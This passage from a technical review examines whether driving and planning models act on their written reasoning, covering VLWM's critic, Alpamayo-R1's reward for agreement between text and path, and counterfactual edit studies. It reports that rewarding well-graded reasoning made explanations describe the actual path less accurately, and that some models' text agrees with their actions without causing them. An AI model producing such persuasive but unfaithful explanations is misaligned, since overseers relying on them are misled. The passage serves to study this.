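VLWM can write one plan and stop, or it can write several and let a second language model, the critic, choose. The critic reads the goal and a sequence of actions and changes, and returns a cost C, where lower is better. Chen and colleagues trained it without human ratings. They took part of a real sequence and added either the correct next steps or steps from an unrelated task, and they also shuffled some sequences. The critic had to learn that

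C(correct steps added) < C(original) < C(unrelated steps added)

and that shuffling raises the cost. For each pair, training reduces

max(0, 1 + C₊ − C₋)²

where C₊ is the cost of the better sequence and C₋ the cost of the worse one. If the costs are 2.0 and 2.5, the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25, and it disappears once the gap reaches 1. A small extra term keeps the costs close to zero.

The critic sees no images, so its choice between candidates depends only on the text, as in FOREWARN. It also uses the predicted changes. In a test of finding the point where a sequence reached its goal, before irrelevant steps began, its accuracy was 96.9% with the predicted changes and 88.1% with the actions alone. On first-person kitchen recordings, which were not in its training data, the corresponding figures were 90.1% and 64.0%.

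But the critic outputs a cost without an explanation, and some of its choices are poor. For making beef tacos, the lowest-cost plan (−4.86) was sensible, while the highest-cost plan (3.03) began with an unintelligible step about a slow cooker. For using a "tapping gun", though, the lowest-cost plan (−7.58) inserted a new head before removing the old one and ended by filling the gun with disposable scoops.

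On COIN, a benchmark of household tasks, VLWM predicted the next three steps correctly in 27.9% of cases, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier system, and it also led on four steps. On another benchmark, CrossTask, it led on three steps and was very slightly behind on four. These scores count only exact matches with the reference plans, which is a harsh standard because those plans are often incomplete.

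Chen and colleagues therefore asked five people to compare plans in pairs, and converted 550 comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. VLWM with the critic scored 1261 and the much larger Llama 4 Maverick scored 1099, which means VLWM would be expected to win about 72% of comparisons between them. The paper also reports a 27% improvement from searching over plans instead of writing one straight out. But that figure matches a comparison with a version rated 992, which the paper describes as choosing the plan with the highest cost, so it doesn't show how much searching improves on an ordinary single plan.

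### What the sentences leave out

VLWM's output is meant for a person or another system to carry out. Its tests cover written plans and questions about robot videos, so they don't show how well a robot could act on its predictions. A prediction such as "the eggs are partly cooked" doesn't include the position of the spatula, the force on the pan or the moment to stop stirring, all of which a motor controller needs many times a second.

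The reasoning text in Zawalski and colleagues' work describes movement more closely but still leaves much of the action unspecified. Their program chose from 729 movement phrases, or about 9.5 bits of information, while OpenVLA's action has seven parts with 256 possible values each, or 56 bits. The gripper position and object boxes in the text narrow the choice further, but they are 2D image coordinates and don't give depth or grip force. The network has to get the rest from the image, and a reader of the text can't tell how it did so.

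### Alpamayo-R1 and a reward for agreement

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies written reasoning to driving. The model processes camera images, the car's recent motion, the reasoning and the path as one sequence. A language model writes about 40 tokens of reasoning, such as a decision to move right because of construction barriers. An action expert like the one in π0.5 then turns random numbers into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which cover about six seconds. The action expert draws on the keys and values of both the reasoning tokens and the image tokens, so the path can depend on the scene without depending on the text.

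NVIDIA tried to make the training text more causal than earlier driving explanations. For each of 700,000 clips, an annotator or a language model chose a driving decision, such as yielding or changing lane, from a fixed list. The stated causes had to be visible in the two seconds before the decision, which keeps events the car could not yet have seen out of the text.

Learning from these examples did not ensure that the text and the path agreed, so NVIDIA added reinforcement learning with a program that checks whether they do. The program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text. Another model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 against the reference text. The table shows the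 results for a small version of the driving model.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement of text and path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Adding a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Adding a reward for agreement as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Adding a reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

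When training rewarded only good reasoning, the grader rated the explanations higher, but they described the car's own path less accurately. An inspector who judged the model by how well its explanations were written would therefore have been misled.

The agreement reward fixed much of this, but a path can agree with the text without depending on it. Training can raise the agreement score by making the path follow the text, by making the text predict a path that the images already determine, or by doing both.

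Written reasoning was associated with better driving. In closed-loop simulations of 75 difficult scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a model trained on the same clips to output only a path. The difference in close encounters, 3% against 4%, was within the margin of error. On difficult recordings, the error of the best of six predicted paths fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres with written reasoning. A version that wrote only a list of manoeuvres, without reasons, reduced the error to 0.928 metres, about half as large an improvement.

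A successor, Alpamayo-1.5, followed in 2026. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with mostly yes-or-no questions about what was causing a car's behaviour and what would change it. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, while Cosmos-Reason, the general model behind it, answered 70.6%. OpenREAD, a driving model whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 percentage points below its own parent model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the agreement reward, by tying the text to typical paths, penalises correct reasoning about unusual situations. They acknowledge that this hypothesis is based on three models with different training, not on a controlled experiment.

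### Training with and without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had already questioned whether driving models use their reasoning, in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with written explanations and trained versions of several models with different parts missing. Removing the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, but removing the text inputs about the car's speed, past positions and route lowered them a lot. A model with those inputs but no images or reasoning did as well as the full model or better, much like AD-MLP, the planner that sees no images. Reinforcement learning didn't restore the link between reasoning and planning.

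Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the plan mostly comes from shortcuts. They also propose a quick test that slightly alters the car's recorded speed or past positions and measures how far the planning score falls. A large fall suggests that the planner relies on shortcuts, although a good planner should also respond to the car's speed.

The comparison shows that these models didn't need to learn reasoning to plan well. Because the versions with and without reasoning are different networks, it doesn't show what a model that has learned to reason does with its text. Testing that requires changing the text inside one trained model.

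### Changing the text and watching the path

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) studied four driving models. In AutoVLA, the reasoning comes before the action tokens in a single sequence. In ORION, a separate planner receives a hidden state from the language model instead of the text. The other two were Alpamayo-1.5 and the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which, according to Manalu and colleagues, had learned only from examples, without reinforcement learning.

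They kept the images the same and changed the reasoning in five ways: they deleted it, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted the decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, or negated the decision with a fixed template. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. The effect of an edit is

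Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the average distance between the paths that the model plans with the two texts. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. All figures are in metres.

| Model and recordings | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
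| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having normal-looking reasoning text than on having the right text for the scene. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moved its path by 0.45 metres on DriveLM, but swapping in another scene's decision moved it by about a centimetre. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes to the text's meaning, but the largest of these effects was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

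Blanking the cameras is a severe change, so even a model that followed its text closely might not reach 100% on this scale. But the effects are also small in absolute terms. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average. By comparison, a car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² is about 43 metres behind where it would have been after six seconds at constant speed. Some edits only changed the direction of a small swerve, where two metres would be a full response, and a few paths may have moved much further than the average. Still, in most cases where the new decision was to stop instead of driving on, the path can't have followed it.

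Chembu and colleagues found that the written reasoning had even less influence on the planned path. In one scene, where a car was accelerating through a green light, they gave Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD five false rationales, including one that the light had turned red and the car must brake immediately. With the cameras on, each model planned nearly the same path for all five. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's paths varied with the text, but Alpamayo-1.5's did not.

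The two studies' results on Alpamayo-1.5 therefore conflict. Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events in the model's native format, while Chembu and colleagues used a single scene from nuScenes and judged the paths by eye, so the larger study deserves more weight. Chembu and colleagues also conclude that current driving models produce language in parallel with the path instead of before it. Their own test of OpenREAD counts against this, because the text did affect the path once the images were removed. OpenREAD seems able to use the text but to rely on the cameras when it has them.

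### Agreement and dependence come apart

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited text with its own path. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right on DriveLM, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The text and path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about what a coin toss would give.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.85 agreement that NVIDIA measured, but the models, recordings and checks all differ. NVIDIA's program compares the text with manoeuvres along the path, while Manalu and colleagues check only which side the path ends on. Many of Alpamayo's stated decisions are "nudges", which NVIDIA defines as temporary shifts around an obstacle. If a car nudges left and returns to its lane on a road that bends right, its path will end on the right. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the opposite side from its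 stated direction in 54% of scenes, which may therefore overstate how often its text was wrong.

AutoVLA's stated direction was right 93% of the time on DriveLM, yet replacing its decision with one from another scene barely changed its path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", so the text and the path could both follow that instruction without the text affecting the path. A passenger who compared the text with the car's movements would find the text accurate and could easily conclude that the car was acting on it.

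Changing the scene gave a similar result. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, then had the model write new text and plan a new path. In every case they checked, the new text stopped mentioning the object, which is evidence that the text depends on the images. But the path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's written decision changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

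### Learning from reasoning without writing it

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to plan a path, 70 of them for reasoning, so leaving the reasoning out would save time. The edits suggest that Alpamayo-1.5 would lose little without it. Deleting its text moved the path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did, and Chembu and colleagues saw no change in their scene when they hid the text.

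A model can still benefit from learning to write the text. The clearest evidence is RoboInter, whose implicit version improved on the baseline without writing out any labels. Learning to predict object positions or causes can improve a model's hidden states, which the model can then use directly to choose an action. This could also explain Alpamayo-R1's advantage over the path-only model, since the two differ both in their training and in what they write while driving.

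Better performance after training on reasoning is therefore not evidence that the written reasons determine the actions. The text may accurately describe something the network has learned to detect, yet play no part in a particular decision. Wrong text can still do harm, even when a model is able to act without any text. Alpamayo-1.5 planned almost the same path with no reasoning, but a wrong decision in the text moved the path by more than half a metre.

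Some researchers are replacing written reasoning with reasoning in a model's hidden states. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that text carries little information per token and is slow to produce, and they describe two driving systems that take this approach. LCDrive alternates between proposing actions and predicting their results with a world model, while FutureX runs such predictions only when a scene is complex. An engineer would have to decode the hidden states to learn what either system considered.
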